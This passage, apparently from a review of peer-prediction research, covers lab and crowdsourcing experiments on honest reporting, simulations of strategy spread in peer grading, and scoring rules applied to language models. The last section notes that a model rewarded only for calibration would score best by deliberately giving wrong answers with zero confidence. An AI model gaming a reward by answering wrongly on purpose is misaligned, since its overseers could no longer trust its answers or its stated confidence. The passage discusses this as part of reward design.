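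A control group played alone for a flat 90 cents per round. Two thirds of its members reported every candy honestly, although they had nothing to gain by it. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play.

In all, 1,988 people played 861 games, but 411 of these were one-player control games, and Gao and colleagues excluded another 37 because a player lost the connection.

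### Four payment tables, none of them strongly truthful

A single dishonest player is enough to disqualify a group, so the absence of honest games in treatments 3 and 4 is less striking than it sounds. If two thirds of players were honest, as in the control group, only 20 percent of randomly chosen groups of four would be entirely honest. Individual behaviour is better evidence. Twenty percent of players were honest throughout in treatment 3 and 16 percent in treatment 4, far fewer than in the control group. Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of the payments, because the control group also differed in that its members did not see anyone else's claims.

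Honesty paid over three times as much as a shared constant answer in treatment 4, but this is not enough to make the treatment a test of strong truthfulness, because players can also give different constant answers. If three always claim M&M's and the fourth always claims gummy bears, the three earn $1.50 each and the fourth earns 10 cents, an average of $1.15. In treatment 3, the same split is an equilibrium and pays $1.35 on average, compared with 91 cents for honesty.

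The split is not an equilibrium in treatment 4, because the fourth player would gain five cents by joining the others. But treatment 4 still has an equilibrium that pays more than the honest one. In it, players with gummy bears claim to have M&M's about 5 percent of the time, and each player expects about 51 cents instead of 50.

Treatment 4 also gave players very little reason to be honest. With three honest peers, a player with gummy bears expects 39 cents from telling the truth and 37 from lying. If one of the three always claims M&M's, she expects 51 cents from the truth and 59 from lying. A few players drawn to the largest number in the table could therefore have made lying pay more than honesty for everyone else.

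The experiment shows that strict properness is not enough to make people report honestly, even when they know the payments and understand the game well enough to pass a quiz. None of the four rules was strongly truthful, so the experiment does not show how people behave under a strongly truthful rule.

The set-up also made coordination unusually easy. Players stayed with the same partners, saw the others' claims after every round and received their signals without effort. Gao and colleagues propose reshuffling the groups each round and testing tasks in which honesty takes more effort than the alternatives.

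### Tasks that take work

In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) object that a repeated game that takes no effort is far from what online workers normally do. They asked workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd, a tedious task with a correct answer of 34. Some workers first read that such images contained 60 devices on average, which gave them a tempting but badly wrong answer. Others read that the average was 34.

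The simplest bonus rewarded a count within one of another worker's. The peer truth serum, which pays more for agreement on a rare answer, took a simplified form. Workers earned one cent for matching another worker near the stated average and six cents for matching anywhere else. The table shows how far the average count in each group was from 34:

| Payment | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
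| Flat 5 cents | 1.1 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for a "reasonable count" | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 1 cent, plus 4 for agreement | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 cent, plus peer truth serum | not tested | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 7.2 | 11.7 | 8.2 |

With the misleading hint, the peer truth serum reduced the error by about 85 percent compared with flat pay. If the workers had all agreed to answer "10", they could have collected six cents each without counting, so this rule is not strongly truthful either. But the workers did the task only once, could not see anyone else's answer and had no obvious number to agree on except 60, which paid badly. Faltings and colleagues did not measure how many workers answered without counting, but under this rule the answers peaked clearly at the true value.

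The size of the improvement is less certain. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a group's average error can be small even if its members count badly. Faltings and colleagues also ran the treatments one after another instead of assigning workers to them at random. When they repeated the flat-pay version, paying one cent instead of five, the error with the misleading hint fell from 5.6 to 2.8. Part of the apparent benefit may therefore come from differences in who accepted the work.

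A test with a better rule took place in an artificial intelligence course at the Swiss university EPFL. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, developed a version of the peer truth serum that estimates how common each answer is from the reports. If an answer makes up a share R of all reports, agreeing with a peer on it earns 1/R − 1 and disagreeing costs 1. Suppose that a tenth of all reports say "mistake not found". A grader who gives this answer without looking earns 9 one time in ten and loses 1 the other nine times, so she earns nothing on average. Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium if there are enough tasks and if seeing an answer raises the probability that a peer sees it too by a larger factor than it raises the probability of any other answer. The only other equilibria that pay as much are those in which everyone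 relabels the answers in the same way.

Radanovic and colleagues had students grade one another's quizzes for bonus points. One group received a constant reward, one received points for agreement and one received points under the new rule, and the groups switched schemes from quiz to quiz. The researchers counted errors by comparing the students' grades with those given by teaching assistants. On the third quiz, students made errors in 6.9 percent of grades under the new rule, 10.5 percent under simple agreement and 12.0 percent with a constant reward.

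Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing strong truthfulness in people, and its result supports the rule. But only 46 students graded the third quiz. The first two quizzes, in which each student graded four partial solutions instead of ten, showed no significant difference. Radanovic and colleagues also capped each student's points, which the theory does not allow for. The students had the correct solutions while grading, which made honest grading easier than in most courses.

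Lehmann describes a larger experiment, by Karger and colleagues, in which 1,284 people made ten forecasts. Some received no reward for accuracy, some earned money according to the real outcomes, and some earned more the closer they came to the predictions of a panel of skilled forecasters. Both paid groups were significantly more accurate than the unpaid one, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers recruited the panel separately and paid it for accuracy, so participants had good reason to expect honest peers, which is the condition under which strict properness makes honest reporting the best choice. Lehmann doubts that the result would carry over to groups that score each other.

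### Betting on what others will say

*Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025) introduces the most transparent of these mechanisms, *peer betting*, for yes-or-no questions. The payer announces what share of people it expects to say yes. If the actual share is higher, everyone who said yes earns the difference and everyone who said no loses it. If it is lower, the payments go the other way. A person whose experience is "yes" has reason to think that yes is more common than the payer expected, so she should bet on it by answering yes. If everyone gives the same answer, the rule cancels all bets.

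In the first experiment, 210 students saw pairs of boxes with different mixtures of blue and yellow balls and guessed which box the computer had chosen. Before each guess, they could see one ball from the chosen box if they counted the zeros in a grid of digits. Compared with a flat fee, peer betting made them 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do this work, and paying them directly for correct guesses made them 23 points more likely. Under all three forms of payment, participants who saw a ball mostly guessed the box that its color made more likely.

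Peer betting has the same loophole as treatment 4 of the candy game. Suppose one box holds 80 yellow and 20 blue balls and the other holds 40 yellow and 60 blue. Honest participants then earn about 8 pence each per pick, while a group of 70 in which all but one choose the first box would average about 37 pence. The participants worked separately, and there was no sign in their picks that they tried anything like this.

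Baillon and colleagues showed participants how the payments worked. They did not hint that honesty was the best strategy, as Lehmann notes of an earlier version of the paper. The extra effort must therefore have come from the payments and not from an assurance that honesty was best.

### When people have a reason to lie

Baillon and colleagues ran a second experiment on a more sensitive subject, because people had little reason to lie about a coloured ball. In October and November 2020, 642 students in the UK said whether each of eight statements about breaching Covid guidance was true of them. One statement was that they had stood less than two metres from the next person in a queue during the past week. The previous week's answers served as the expected share.

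With peer betting, students were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit a breach than with a flat fee in the first week, and 8 to 9 points more likely in the second. Showing the previous week's figures to another group on a flat fee made no difference. When the statements said "at least twice" instead of "at least once", betting had no effect. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to blame a repeated breach on others, so admitting it is more uncomfortable.

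Nobody knows what the students had done, so the extra admissions are only indirect evidence of honesty. The rule also gave students another reason to admit a breach, because anyone who expected this week's participants to be more candid than last week's would profit by answering "true", whatever their own behaviour had been. Comparison with the group that only saw the figures does not rule this out, because that group had no bet to win.

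Students who grade each other may all benefit from false grades. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, saw students in real classes give every submission the maximum grade, which earns everyone full marks if the course simply averages the grades. Uninformed reporting therefore also occurs outside the laboratory, although these students gained from the grades themselves and not from payments for agreement.

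### Being told that honesty pays

In most experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict, researchers tell participants only that they will earn the most by telling the truth, without explaining the payments. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it would work just as well if the researchers calculated no scores, as long as participants believed them. The method resembles an old psychology technique in which researchers pretend to connect people to a lie detector.

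In the best-known example, *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) anonymously asked more than 2,000 psychologists about their own dubious research practices. They gave one group a link to Prelec's paper and told them that the scoring method rewarded truthful answers with donations to charity. This group admitted to more, especially to practices that respondents considered hard to defend.

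The payments themselves probably contributed little to this result, because the psychologists could not work out what an answer would earn and the money went to someone else. Lehmann adds that the theory did not apply. Honesty is an equilibrium under the truth serum only if respondents expect others to be honest, yet the survey also asked them how many guilty colleagues would admit what they had done.

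Other experiments tell participants that honest answers will earn them more money, then compare their answers with a known truth or with real choices. Lehmann describes several by Weaver and Prelec, in which people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Participants who were told that honesty paid claimed to recognise fewer of the invented names. When the researchers also paid for every name that people claimed to recognise, this assurance removed almost all of the resulting exaggeration.

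In another of their experiments, people donated 44 percent of their earnings when the donation was real, but said they would donate 77 percent when it was hypothetical. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure to 47 percent. Barrage and Lee found that the assurance had a weaker effect when students voted on donations to a public good. Forty percent voted in favour when the donation was real and 81 percent when it was hypothetical. The assurance lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66 percent, and a warning that people tend to overstate their generosity lowered it about as much.

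The assurance sometimes has no effect. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic found that it did not change answers about health, well-being and language skills, where people presumably had little reason to lie. Schoenegger found that it changed answers to four of seven philosophical questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. In Faltings and colleagues' counting task, workers under the Bayesian Truth Serum made larger errors than workers on flat pay, whether or not they were given a hint. The instructions came from an earlier study in which, according to Lehmann, they had improved accuracy. In the counting task, 28.5 percent of workers under the Bayesian Truth Serum found the task difficult, compared with 9 percent under the other payments, so confusion may have outweighed any gain in honesty.

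Lehmann concludes from these studies together that the assurance improves accuracy slightly but reliably. There is much less evidence about the truth serum's payments. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, participants received no assurance but saw their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on. This suggests that people can learn from the payments that exaggerating does not earn them more. But when Frank and colleagues asked people to report coin tosses and dice rolls, with extra pay for heads and high numbers, the assurance reduced cheating, and showing scores after each report as well made little difference. Many researchers also change the incentives by giving a bonus only to the highest scorers, which can make a risky answer more attractive than an honest one.

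Unlike the payment table in the candy game, an assurance does not show participants how to earn more by lying. But the researcher cannot know that it is true, because that depends on what the other participants believe and report. Lehmann found that the truth serum's assumptions evidently did not hold in a survey of energy experts by Zhou and colleagues. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by more than 50 percent, received high scores, but those who predicted a rise in between received negative scores. An expert who sincerely expected a rise of 40 percent would have scored better by lying. Lehmann warns that participants who discover such cases may stop trusting experimenters, and the assurance works only if participants trust it.

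## Simulated agents and recorded peer grades

Many players in the candy game did not start at an equilibrium. They tried one strategy, saw what it earned and switched to another. Theorems that compare equilibria don't describe this process, because they assume that everyone has already settled on a strategy. A simulation can start agents from any mixture of strategies and follow them as they adjust, or give them fixed habits and measure what each habit earns. It can also test many payment rules on the same class.

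### How strategies spread

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, borrowed a model that biologists use to study evolution. *Replicator dynamics* describes a very large population in which each agent follows one strategy and sometimes switches to a better-paid one. Let x be the share of agents using a strategy, U its average payment against the current population, and A the average payment of all agents. The share then changes at the rate

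x(U − A)

A strategy becomes more common when it earns more than average and less common when it earns less. The agents do not need to know how signals are correlated or predict what others will do.

In the earlier two-signal example, suppose that half the agents are honest, half always say "1", and the payer uses output agreement. Honest agents earn 0.625 on average and the others earn 0.775, so the overall average is 0.70. The honest share falls at the rate 0.5 × (0.625 − 0.70), or 3.75 percentage points per unit of time, and it keeps falling until almost nobody is honest. If 80 percent start out honest, honest agents earn 0.67 and the others earn 0.64, so the honest share grows. The starting mixtures that lead to honesty are called the *basin of attraction* of honesty.

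### Why higher pay for honesty widens the basin

Many rules pay both agents in a pair the same amount. Write a for what two honest agents earn, d for what two agents using some rival strategy earn, and b for what each earns when one is honest and the other uses the rival strategy. If a and d are both at least as large as b, honesty spreads when its share of the population is above

(d − b)/[(a − b) + (d − b)]

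Raising a or lowering d reduces this threshold. It is below one half exactly when a is greater than d, so honesty wins from more than half of the possible mixtures if it pays more than its rival. The earlier examples give:

| Rule and rival strategy | a | b | d | Honest share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, always "1" | 0.70 | 0.55 | 1.00 | above 75% |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, always "1" | 0.195 | 0 | 0 | any |
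| Dasgupta and Ghosh, merging two of three grades | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.34 | above 80% |

This is a reason to want strong truthfulness even when agents have no foresight. Agents who only copy what has worked are more likely to end up honest if honesty is the best-paid outcome, even if none of them knows it is. They may still end up elsewhere, however. When both agents in a pair earn the same, replicator dynamics never lowers the population's average payment, but the population may get stuck at a combination of strategies that pays less than honesty and that no small change improves.

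### Seven rules and 104 questions

To make the signals realistic, Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes used 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The assessments covered 104 questions, such as how well an essay presented its ideas. Nine questions had two possible grades, 67 had three, 25 had four and three had five. For each question, they estimated how common each level of quality was and how often students gave each grade to work of that quality.

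They then let simulated populations learn. On a three-grade question, agents could report honestly, always give one of the three grades, merge the lower two or the upper two, or shift every grade up or down by one. The researchers drew 100 random starting mixtures of these eight strategies for each question and rule, and counted how many led to honesty. On average, one agent in eight was honest at the start.

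Honesty did poorly under output agreement and Miller and colleagues' method, where populations could end up always reporting the same grade even when honesty was also an equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, extended to more than two grades, did well on some questions and badly on others, because agents often earned more by merging neighbouring grades than by reporting honestly. The Correlated Agreement rule, which also rewards reports that are positively correlated but not identical, was one of the two best.

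The other was a logarithmic version of the peer truth serum, but only with an unlimited number of graders per submission. It divides the share of a submission's other graders who gave the same grade by that grade's share among all reports, and pays the logarithm of the result. With only three other graders, the first share is very noisy. The logarithm penalises a share that is too low more than it rewards one that is too high by the same amount, so the noise lowers honest graders' average pay. Graders who all give the same grade avoid this noise. In a test with two signals, constant reporting could still take over even with 16 other graders if enough agents started with it.

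A seventh rule, by Jurca and Faltings, works only for two signals, so the researchers tested it separately. It pays nothing when everyone gives the same answer, so uniform answers are no longer an equilibrium. The simulated populations still settled very close to uniform answers, with nearly everyone giving one answer and a few giving the other. The same kind of split paid well in the candy game.

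The success of the Correlated Agreement rule depends partly on how the researchers handled ties. In the earlier three-grade example, merging two grades earns 0.34, the same as honesty, so neither strategy would displace the other. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes subtracted a tiny amount from the payoff of every dishonest strategy that uses the signal, reasoning that someone who has done the work will find it simpler to tell the truth. That is plausible, but it means that when strategies tie, honesty spreads because of this assumption rather than the payment.

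The choice of which strategies to simulate matters even more. Under replicator dynamics, a strategy that nobody uses at the start can never appear, and the researchers did not include grading by an easy cue such as essay length. In the earlier example with Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, graders would shift from honesty to this cue once about 28 percent of them followed it.

### Learners with a memory

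*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two agents who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions under a version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. An agent gains a dollar if her current report matches the peer's current report and loses a dollar if it matches the peer's previous one. Each agent keeps a running total of what each of four strategies would have earned: reporting honestly, swapping the answers, always saying "yes" and always saying "no". She tends to choose the strategy with the highest total.

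Always saying "yes" therefore gains a dollar whenever the peer says "yes" and loses it again on the next question, so its total stays between minus one dollar and one dollar. The totals for honesty and swapping are exact opposites. If both agents lean towards honesty, honesty earns more and they lean further towards it. The same happens if both lean towards swapping. If they lean in opposite directions, both lose money until one starts to lean the other way.

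Feng and colleagues prove that the two agents eventually both become honest or both swap, provided that their signals are positively correlated and that they commit quickly enough to a strategy with a growing lead. The payments don't favour honesty over swapping. These learners can both end up swapping without trying to coordinate, whereas Shnayder and colleagues had doubted that shared relabelling matters, because agents would have to coordinate on it. People are less likely to end up swapping, since most start with some inclination to answer the question as asked.

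The weaker assumption that agents have *no regret* does not guarantee that they learn to be honest. An agent has no regret if, in the long run, it earns on average at least as much as the best single strategy would have earned against the same reports. Feng and colleagues prove that for every rule whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent reports, some pair of no-regret agents never becomes honest. The agents in their proof agree in advance on a sequence of answers that ignores the questions. Their simulations add little support for the positive result because the code generated signals that did not meet the theorem's condition, as they acknowledge in a later revision of the paper.

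Learning can also change what an answer means. Most theorems assume that a grader's impression is either "good" or "bad", but real impressions vary by degree, so the grader has to choose a threshold for reporting "good". *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (2025) shows that only some thresholds are equilibria under well-known payment rules, and that gradual adjustment leads agents away from some of those equilibria.

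For example, suppose impressions follow a bell curve, two graders' impressions have a correlation of 0.6, and everyone calls the best 10 percent of essays "good". A grader whose impression is exactly at the cutoff expects her peer to write "good" with probability 0.26. Under output agreement, she does better to write "bad", so the cutoff rises until almost no essay is "good". Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, she writes "good" because 0.26 exceeds the usual 0.10, so the cutoff falls until half of all essays are "good". The reports still carry information, but they no longer identify the top tenth.

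### A simulated class

*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives simulated students fixed habits instead of letting them learn. Each student submits work with a true score from 0 to 10, averaging 7, and grades four classmates. Graders differ in leniency and effort, and those who make more effort form a less noisy impression of the work.

The researchers measured two things. The first is how much a student gains by misreporting. In a class of 100, between 10 and 90 students already use a dishonest strategy, and one honest student switches to it. Her gain is the change in her rank when the class is ordered by payment. The dishonest strategies were giving everyone a 10, giving everyone a 7, moving each grade halfway towards 7, merging neighbouring grades, adding random noise, and correcting for one's own leniency.

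The second is *measurement integrity*, the extent to which payments reflect the quality of each student's reports. Theorems about expected payments do not guarantee this. In the two-signal example, an honest agent earns 0.195 per bonus task on average under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, but her total over four independent bonus tasks is negative about 17 percent of the time. This variation matters when the payment is part of a course grade. Burrell and Schoenebeck point out that an 80 percent chance of an A and a 20 percent chance of an F is not the same as a B.

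To measure integrity, they simulated classes of 500 honest graders for up to 15 assignments and compared each student's payment with her squared error, the squared difference between her grades and the true scores. They repeated both tests on 10,857 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, using the course's final grades as the true scores. They tested the strategies by altering one student's recorded grades at a time. They did not test the strategy of correcting for one's own leniency, because the records do not show how lenient each student was.

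The simplest rule they tested pays graders more the closer they are to the average grade for each submission. Another version first uses a statistical model to estimate each grader's leniency and reliability. They also tested a family of *pairing rules*, which pay according to how much more often two grades occur together on the same submission than on different ones. If r is this ratio for the two grades on the bonus task and s is the ratio for the penalty tasks, the logarithmic version pays

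1 + ln r − s

When both graders are honest, the expected payment equals the mutual information between their grades. The payer can estimate the ratios by counting pairs of grades or by using the statistical model. The table summarises the results, with the last column referring to the real class:

| Rule | Guarantee in theory | Payments track accuracy | Misreporting raised rank |
|---|---|---|---|
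| Closeness to average grade | none | very well | often |
| Closeness, with statistical model | none | very well | often |
| Output agreement | honesty can be an equilibrium | moderately | often |
| Peer truth serum | weaker than an honest equilibrium | poorly | rarely |
| Correlated Agreement | approximately informed truthful | poorly | sometimes |
| Logarithmic pairing, from counts | approximately strongly truthful | poorly | often |
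| Logarithmic pairing, with statistical model | approximately strongly truthful | moderately | rarely |

In the simulated class, the last rule was the most robust. On average, switching to any of the dishonest strategies essentially never improved a student's rank, no matter how many classmates were already using it. The other leading rules rewarded students well for giving everyone a 10 once most of the class did so.

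### When guarantees fail to predict robustness

Burrell and Schoenebeck conclude that theoretical guarantees are noisy predictors of measured robustness. The two logarithmic pairing rules have the same guarantee, but only the one with the statistical model resisted misreporting in the real class. The peer truth serum has a weaker guarantee than output agreement but resisted misreporting better.

A shortage of data probably explains much of this. The guarantee for the pairing rules depends on how accurately the ratios are estimated. In spring 2019, a typical assignment had about 24 submissions with five graders each, and the rule used half of the submissions to estimate the ratios for the other half. It therefore had roughly 120 pairs of grades from which to estimate the frequencies of 121 possible combinations. Kong's determinant rule, which makes honesty a best reply whatever peers do, does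 even worse. It needs 22 tasks for 11 possible grades, and with four tasks it pays everyone zero.

### Accuracy and robustness pull apart

Rules that measured accuracy best were also the easiest to exploit. Hedging, or moving every grade halfway towards 7, was especially profitable under the two closeness rules. A rule that rewards accuracy also rewards hedging, because extreme impressions are often mistakes. An unbiased grader who looks at each submission once has an average squared error of 1.89, which falls to about 1.00 before rounding if she moves her grades halfway towards 7.

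A hedged grade is a misreport if the payer asks "What did you think?", but it is the honest answer to "What is your best estimate of the true score?", because it combines the grader's impression with what she knows about the class. Giving everyone a 10 is dishonest under either question. Burrell and Schoenebeck count hedging as strategic, so part of the trade-off they find comes from their definition.

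The trade-off also appears within a single family of rules. Burrell (2023), in *Simulation-Based Approaches for Evaluating Information Elicitation Mechanisms and Information Aggregation Algorithms*, finds that the pairing rules that use a statistical model resist misreporting much better when they correct for each grader's estimated leniency, and presents this correction as a stark example of the trade-off. A lenient grader's reports are further from the true scores, but a rule that removes her leniency before calculating payments no longer penalises her for it.

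Even the best rules measured effort only roughly. In a variant of the simulation that ranked students by effort instead of accuracy, the closeness rule with a statistical model typically placed the harder-working student higher in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. *Better Peer Grading through Bayesian Inference* cites Burrell and Schoenebeck's work and argues that peer prediction's restrictive assumptions make it unsuitable for most practical peer-grading systems.

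### Checking the condition against the records

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is strongly truthful if one grader's seeing a grade makes a peer less likely to see any other grade. In the online-course data, Shnayder and colleagues found that this condition held for only about a third of the 67 three-grade questions and for none of the 28 questions with four or five grades. On these longer scales, neighbouring grades tended to occur together. For example, one student's 2 out of 5 made another's 3 more likely. The Correlated Agreement rule is informed truthful on all 104 questions. On roughly half of them it is also strongly truthful, apart from possible ties when two graders use different relabellings.

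These figures describe what students reported, which may differ from what they thought. The platform did not score the graders, and some submitted minimal feedback without much thought. The conclusion would still hold if careless students gave everything the same grade. If a share u of reports were constant in this way, every entry in the table of correlations would be multiplied by (1 − u)², but none would change sign, and the condition depends only on the signs.

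Other grading habits would change the signs. If half the students are lenient and add a point to every grade, neighbouring grades occur together more often than the underlying impressions do, and the condition can appear to fail when it holds. Students who grade by length would produce correlations that reflect length instead of quality. The simulations based on these data have the same weakness, because they treat the recorded grades as honest signals.

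## Language models as the agents being scored

Researchers apply scoring rules to language models in two ways. One is to put the rule in the prompt. The model's parameters stay the same and the model receives nothing for a good score, so the rule matters only if the model acts on what it has read. The other is to score each answer during training and adjust the parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This changes the model's behavior even if the model never sees the rule.

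### A threshold in the prompt

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so guessing can't lower the score. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating a different rule in the prompt: a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores t, a threshold such as 0.75. If a model gives its answer a probability p of being right, its expected score is p for answering and t for abstaining, so it should answer only if p is above t. Like the earlier choice between a bet and a lottery ticket, the model's choice shows only whether p is above or below the threshold.

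Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow such a rule. The test used 1,000 short factual questions and four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of training. With the threshold at 0.75, all 12 versions scored between about 0.48 and 0.69 points per question, less than the 0.75 they would have scored by never answering. They may have misjudged what they knew, since they got only 35 to 61 percent of the questions right when told to answer everything. Moon therefore checked whether the threshold affected their decisions at all.

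The threshold had little effect on how often the models abstained. On a subset of 500 questions, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. Some versions made inconsistent decisions on up to 40 percent of questions, such as declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

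The models might have failed to follow the rule because they lacked a usable estimate of p. To test this, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, told it the probability that the answer was right, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If that probability is 70 percent, a model following the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 50 percent and abstains at 90 percent. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly).

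Larger models seem to respond more to the threshold. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they too scored lower than they would have by never answering.

A payer can also apply the threshold outside the model, by asking the model whether its answer is right, converting its response into a probability and discarding answers whose probability is below t. Raising the threshold then never increases the number of answers. In Moon's tests, this method did clearly better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the line at a threshold of 0.75.

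### Probabilities and decisions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a particular condition. The four tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. In one version of the prompt, they told the models they would score the estimate by its squared error, a rule that makes honest reporting the best choice. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, this instruction changed the estimates about as much as asking the same question again. The estimates of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model, changed much more.

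A model that gives a stable answer may be maximising its score and already reporting its belief, or it may be ignoring the rule. An improper rule could distinguish these cases. Under the linear rule, for example, a score-maximiser that believes 70 percent should report 100. Yamin and colleagues did not test an improper rule. They avoid assuming that a model values any particular reward, and note that rewards are difficult to offer credibly in a simulation.

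Yamin and colleagues instead compared the stated probabilities with decisions that the same models made in separate conversations, where they could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Suppose that a model gives two groups of patients a 40 percent chance of heart disease but diagnoses it only in the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out. They found such information in all 16 combinations of model and task, but it was usually of little practical value. Knowing the decision as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout.

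These tests can show that a stated probability is not the whole basis for a decision, but they can't show that a report is honest, because a model that misreported consistently in both conversations could pass.

### Betting with fictional money

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models predict whether six other models would answer each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In one version, the predicting models gave only a yes or no. In the other, they started with a million fictional coins, staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and were told to finish with as many coins as possible.

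Predictions were right 81.5 percent of the time with betting and 79.1 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance. In the first of four rounds, before any feedback, the betting models were right 75 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the others. The betting models improved faster afterwards, perhaps because they saw their balance as well as their results. These results don't measure honesty, because the best prediction is the more likely outcome in both versions.

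The stakes are a better test. A model that believes its prediction is right with probability p expects to gain s(2p − 1) from a stake of s. This gain is proportional to the stake, so a model that maximises expected coins should put 100,000 on each of its surest predictions until its balance runs out, and one coin on each of the rest. Given the models' balances, this would have meant roughly 850 stakes of 100,000, but they placed only 170 stakes of 40,000 or more.

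Instead, they staked more when they were more likely to be right:

| Stake in coins | Predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 74% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89% |
| More than 40,000 | 170 | 99% |

Stakes that vary with confidence are useful to anyone reading the forecasts, but the payment rule does not explain why the models varied them. A bet at even odds pays linearly in the stake, so a risk-neutral agent has no reason to scale its stake to its confidence. The models may have acted like cautious gamblers, or they may have imitated how people write about betting. Asking them directly for their confidence might have worked as well, but the pilot did not test this.

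### A scoring rule as a training reward

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. Developers often reward only correct answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q alongside each answer and added a quadratic score to the reward:

c − (q − c)²

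where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best to state p as its confidence. It then scores p² on average, so it also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 70 percent chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if the model states 70 percent, and 0.45 if it states 90 percent.

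The reward for correctness is essential. If the reward were only −(q − c)², the same honest answer would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn 0, the highest possible score. Damani and colleagues warn that training models only for calibration encourages this strategy.

With the logarithmic rule in place of the quadratic one, an honest answer that has probability p of being correct earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. This is negative when p is below about 65 percent, so on hard questions the model would again score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded rule avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

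They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. The table compares the resulting model with one trained the ordinary way and with the model before training. *Calibration error* is measured by grouping answers by stated confidence, then averaging the gap between the confidence in each group and the share of its answers that were right.

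| | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and quadratic score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model was right 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 37 points, as would be expected if it gave nearly every answer with full confidence. Training with the quadratic score almost eliminated this error on the kind of question used in training, with little loss of accuracy. On other kinds of question, it roughly halved the error.

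When Damani and colleagues trained the same base model on maths problems, the quadratic score reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy at about 73 percent. On five other datasets, it reduced the error from 0.49 to 0.25.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of instructions. When they asked the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error on the first kind of question fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the quadratic score had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip this analysis.

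### Peer prediction without an answer key

The quadratic reward requires someone to check the answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, want to test and train models on questions that nobody can reliably check. They adapt Schoenebeck and Yu's mechanism, in which an expert predicts one agent's report before and after seeing another's. The expert here is a small language model, and the score works as follows:

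1. Several models, called *participants*, answer the same question in their own words.
2. The expert sees three earlier questions with answers from two of the participants, the *source* and the *target*. It also sees the new question and the source's answer to it.
3. The researchers read off the probability that the expert gives to the exact text of the target's answer. They do not have to ask for it, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text.
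4. They repeat this without showing the expert any of the source's answers.
5. The source earns the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

If seeing the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the source earns ln 10, or about 2.3. Each participant takes a turn as source and as target with every other participant.

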